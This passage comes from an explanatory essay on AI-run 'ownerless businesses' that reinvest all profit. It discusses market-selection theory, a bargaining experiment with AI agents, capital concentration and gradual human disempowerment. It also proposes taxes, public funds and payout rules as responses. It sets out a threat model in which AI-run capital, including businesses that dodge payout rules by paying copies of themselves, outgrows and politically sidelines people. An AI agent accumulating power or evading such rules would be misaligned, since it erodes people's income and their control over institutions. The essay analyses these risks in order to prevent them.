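| Patient and very wrong | 0.98 | 70% | 0.087 | −0.107 |

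The patient investor who is slightly wrong ends up with everything. Accuracy decides the outcome only between investors who are about equally patient.

Bets on a fair coin show how an investor with accurate beliefs gains wealth. Two investors start with $50 each and spend nothing on consumption. One correctly puts $25 on heads and $25 on tails. The other believes heads has a 60% chance, so puts $30 on heads and $20 on tails. They split the $100 in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side. The accurate investor ends with $45.45 if the coin lands heads and $55.56 if it lands tails. The average is $50.51, a gain of about 1% a round at the other's expense. As the accurate investor gets richer, the market price of a bet on heads moves from 55 cents towards the correct 50 cents.

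An ownerless business that reinvests everything resembles a very patient investor, one with a discount factor β close to 1, so it could outlast households that forecast more accurately. It would not need a goal of getting rich. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), reports that markets also select among fixed rules of behaviour, even when nobody chose those rules for a good reason. An investor who saves at the highest rate and spreads bets according to the true probabilities eventually controls all the wealth.

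Paying dividends can ruin a company. The survey describes a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while some other firms have a chance of lasting forever. Dividends use up the reserves that a firm needs to survive bad years. If agents that paid out less survived longer, market selection would make them more common, unless owners who wanted an income replaced them.

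These results depend heavily on their assumptions, including that investors live forever and that the economy's total resources can't grow without limit. Blume and Easley note that in a growing economy, investors' willingness to accept uneven consumption over time can also determine who survives. The economist Borovicka finds that the results don't hold for some other preferences, which he considers a better fit to real asset prices.

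### When the wrong investor wins

The results also fail in incomplete markets, where investors can't bet on everything. Blume and Easley's survey gives an example with a single asset that doubles an investor's money each period. One investor knows this. Another believes it triples the money, so he saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after nine periods the accurate investor has less than 3% of their combined wealth.

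The accurate investor would bet against the optimist, but the market has no contract for that bet. In a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing contracts makes the optimist lose everything instead. The survey also cites a market with only money and one risky asset, in which a patient investor with correct beliefs is driven out.

Real markets are incomplete. A worker can't easily sell a share of the next decade's wages, and a candle shop can't insure against its agent misjudging demand. The theory therefore doesn't predict that ownerless businesses would win, or that the winners would be good at investing. An agent that overestimated its profits and reinvested too much might outgrow a more sensible one.

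Adding the missing contracts might not help households either. People with mistaken beliefs can use these contracts to bet away what they own, and they would often be betting against better-informed agents. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which borrowing limits or trading costs are desirable for this kind of reason.

### Whether better agents get better deals

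In the 42-year version of the projection, ownerless businesses earn 15% while households earn 7%. They could earn more if their agents were better at bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a better model gets its user a better deal.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend in a week-long market for their own belongings. A Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the bargaining without checking back with them. The employees carried out the deals from one version of the market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

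The company also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

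People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and the stronger model in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for higher asking prices.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, which is good evidence that the better model caused the price gap. But the sample was small, and the participants were all volunteers from Anthropic, which sells the better model. The gap is also a transfer from one side of the trade to the other. An Opus seller got $24.18 on average from a Haiku buyer but only $18.63 from an Opus buyer, so the advantage largely disappears when everyone has a good agent.

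This experiment is weak evidence for a lasting return of 15%. A household can rent the same model as an ownerless business, and nothing in the results suggests that an agent bargains better without an owner. The experiment is better evidence of an advantage for people who can afford the best model. If the losers don't notice their disadvantage, they have no reason to switch models, so the advantage could last longer than it would in an ordinary market.

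### The same profit with and without an owner

Suppose workers receive $60 of an economy's $100 income and owners of capital receive the other $40. If AI then doubles total income to $200 but cuts total wages to $20, the owners' income rises to $180.

| | People own the capital | Nobody owns the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $20 | $20 |
| Profits that people can draw | $180 | $0 |
| People's income before taxes and benefits | $200 | $20 |

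If people own the capital, their average income doubles, although a worker with no savings loses two-thirds of their income. The government can tax owners to help that worker, and owners spend some of their money on things other people make. If nobody owns the capital, the $180 is spent on more machines. People still benefit from cheaper goods, and the government can still tax the businesses, but average income falls by 80%.

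Even if humans own the capital, the profits may reach very few people. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would grow without limit once machines could do all the work. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

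Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Meanwhile, workers became more productive and their wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful, this correction disappears, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the capital.

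Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and shareholdings at well over 0.9. The poorest half of Americans hold about 1% of household-owned public shares. Much of their wealth is in ordinary houses, which wouldn't become more productive in an automated economy. Large investors also have better access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

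New founders currently break up some old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop if AI systems start the companies, and the richest families at the time of the transition could then stay richest. The largest fortunes would belong to those who started rich, saved the most, took the right amount of risk and committed their heirs to doing the same. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly. They also expect slow-spending charitable foundations to own more and more capital. An ownerless business would put off spending longer than any of these, because it has no heirs to restrain.

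Reinvesting everything can ruin an agent, so how much it risks matters. If an agent can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, its capital grows fastest when it bets 20% of it each time, at about 2% a bet. If it bets half its capital each time, it eventually loses nearly all of it, even though every bet is favourable on average.

A reader's comment below the essay objects that AI systems, not wealthy families, would end up owning the capital. It cites *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which disputes the idea that people could live comfortably as owners while AI did the work. According to the comment, fast technological change would create new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know which to buy before people did. A person who owned a fund holding every listed company wouldn't need to know which to buy, but the fund would miss any growth in ownerless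 businesses, which have no shares to buy.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) questions the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero and the claim that taxing capital is essentially the only remedy. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could take a larger share of income if some important work still needed people. Their prediction requires customers to see the machine version as a close enough substitute, even if machines don't do every job. If people spend more and more of their income on human musicians and nurses as everything else gets cheaper, labour keeps a substantial share.

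### Copies that compete for work

The economist Robin Hanson explained in 1994 how copying workers could drive wages down, and developed the argument in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He imagined emulations, computer models of particular people's brains that could do those people's jobs. Suppose an emulation earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone can make $9 an hour by starting another copy, so people keep starting copies until pay falls to about $1 an hour.

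Pay then covers only the cost of staying in existence, which economists call subsistence. A person doing the same work also gets about $1 an hour, which won't buy enough food. Hanson expected people who owned investments to live well, because the emulations' economy would grow very fast, while people with only their labour to sell would need help. He didn't think emulations would necessarily be miserable, since a busy life on low pay can still be worth living.

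The argument applies equally to AI agents that weren't copied from a brain. It depends on cheap and unrestricted copying, so a legal limit on copying like the one Salib and Goldstein propose could keep pay higher. A country with a strict limit would have to compete with countries that had none.

Hanson's argument also suggests that most ownerless agents would stay poor. An agent that only sells its work competes with its own copies, so it has little left to reinvest. The 7% goes to whoever owns things that are harder to copy, such as chips, power stations and land. An ownerless business could take over the economy only by acquiring such assets.

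### Losing influence along with income

People who lose their share of income may also lose the power to get it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could end in catastrophe even if AI improves gradually and no AI system is hostile. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people's economic and political losses reinforce each other. For example, a business with a growing share of capital can fund campaigns for laws that help it grow further.

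Ownerless businesses would make this worse. An agent that runs a copper mine can oppose a clean-air law without having to breathe the air, unlike a human shareholder.

Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about democracy, arguing that people could still demand a say because they could do damage, even if their labour were no longer needed for production. A commenter on their essay, apparently one of Kulveit's co-authors, replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten data centres. A state that feared such weapons would have a reason to control its population more tightly. The commenter's argument seems stronger, because a threat that mainly hurts the people making it gives them little bargaining power.

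*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Angry voters or a financial crisis could interrupt that progress. In the slower projection, voters have 121 years to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can prevent the outcome, but only with a great deal of research, regulation and international coordination. Their argument is about incentives, and no country has yet automated enough of its economy to test it.

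### Whether an economy needs human customers

Some businesses could grow this way even if people had no income to spend, because they could sell to each other. A candle shop would lose its customers, but a copper mine could sell to a chip factory, which could sell to a data centre, which could sell computing to the agent that runs the mine. When an ownerless business reinvests its $7, it buys equipment from somebody, so reinvestment creates demand just as household spending does. In Ely and Szentes's model, this process ends with machines producing only machines.

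The objection has more force during the transition. A shop that loses its human customers can't use its shelves to mine copper, and it may have to sell them for very little. Nearly all the money agents have earned so far has come from people. It would be a long time before an ownerless business that started today could do without human customers.

People could also stop buying from AI. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models traders who spend a fixed fraction of their money on each other's products. Suppose one trader gets 1 unit of benefit for each dollar spent at home and 1.8 for each dollar spent with a rival, and the rival spends all its money with this trader. If the trader buys only at home, it ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of 1. If it buys only from the rival, it has half the money on average and gets a benefit of 0.9. Buying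 from the rival is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the benefit of each dollar.

In some of the model's outcomes with more traders, the weaker traders buy nothing from the most powerful ones and so get no benefit from them. This result depends on the stock of money and the benefits per dollar staying fixed. In practice, prices would change, and cheap AI products would be hard to resist. But the model raises the possibility of two separate economies, with people trading among themselves and AI-run businesses trading with each other.

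People could live in such an economy only if they kept enough land and energy. The argument from comparative advantage is weak here because, although people would always have some work worth offering, the pay might not cover their food.

Suppose an acre of land can either feed one person or hold solar panels that power agents earning $50,000 a year. Whoever owns the acre can rent it out for nearly $50,000, so a year's food from it must cost at least that much. A person who can earn $20,000 a year still has a comparative advantage in something, but can't afford to eat. Horses were in a similar position. They could still pull carts, but once tractors were common, their work was often worth less than their feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

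Unlike horses, people can own land. If the person in the example owns the acre, they can collect the $50,000 in rent and buy food grown on less valuable land. If an ownerless business buys the acre, the business collects the rent instead. Losing their jobs is therefore a greater danger to people who have also sold their land.

Land isn't yet scarce enough for this to happen. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They estimate that about 5% of income goes to natural resources, and think this share could stay low for a long time before solar panels and robot factories filled the available space.

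### Getting the profits to people

A law could require every business to have a human owner, directly or through other companies. If owners then spend $4 of every $7 in profit, AI-run businesses grow no faster than household capital. But owners could still choose to reinvest the profit, and one person might own thousands of AI-run shops. The requirement would also be easy to weaken. Delaware's draft lets a trust be the owner, and if that trust could never pay anyone, the business would have no human owner who could benefit from it. To prevent this, the law would have to require a living person who could demand the money.

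Governments can tax a business whether or not it has an owner. Trammell and Patel favour high and progressive taxes on capital, with special attention to large inheritances. No one would inherit an ownerless business, so inheritance tax would never apply to it. Germany has a similar problem with family foundations and charges them a substitute for inheritance tax every 30 years. Trammell and Patel also treat a tax on consumption as roughly equivalent to one on capital income, because people eventually consume whatever they invest. The two taxes would not be equivalent for a business that never consumes anything, so governments would have to tax its capital or profits.

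In the projection, ownerless capital's share would hold at 1% under a yearly tax of 4% of that capital if it earned 7%. If it earned 15%, the tax would have to be 12%. High returns also make capital easier to move, because the owner can put all new investment in another country. Trammell and Patel estimate that an investor with equal capital in two countries could have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the other after about a decade at 5% returns, but within a year at 100%. Governments would therefore have to coordinate their taxes. Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources could raise at most the roughly 5% of income that they earn.

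Taxing capital also slows growth when growth comes mainly from accumulating it. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth because they see no other way to contain inequality.

A public fund could give a share of the profits to people who had never owned anything. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. An ownerless business has no shares, so the law would have to make it issue some to the fund as a condition of registering. The fund would also need the power to demand dividends, because a 20% stake in a business that never pays out gives people no income. A fund protects people only as long as they can influence the government that controls it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to weaken.

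A limit on retained profit deals most directly with a business that never pays out its profits. American private foundations are a precedent, since nobody owns their profits and they must generally spend about 5% of their assets each year. In the projection, that rule would cut an ownerless business's growth from 7% to 2%, so its share of capital would shrink. But at returns of 15% it would still grow by 10% a year. Trammell and Patel also expect the foundation rule to have little effect when returns are much higher. A limit set as a share of profit would be more effective at those returns.

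| Rule for ownerless businesses | Years until they hold half, earning 7% | Years until they hold half, earning 15% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 121 | 42 |
| Tax of 2% of capital a year | 239 | 50 |
| 20% of profit to a public fund | 184 | 55 |
| Pay out 5% of capital a year | Never | 70 |
| Pay out 60% of profit | Never | 160 |

(These figures ignore what people do with the money they receive. If they saved some of it, ownerless businesses would take longer still.)

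A business without shareholders could meet a payout rule by giving rebates to its customers or money to a public fund. It could also try to avoid the rule by spending its profit on research or on services from copies of itself, so only payments to people or a public fund should count as payouts. The rule should let the business keep a reserve against bad years, which could be larger for businesses that take more risk.

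All of these rules would be easier to pass while ownerless businesses were still small. Starting from 1% of all capital, they would reach 10% in about 63 years if their capital grew 7% a year, or in about 22 years if it grew 15% a year.
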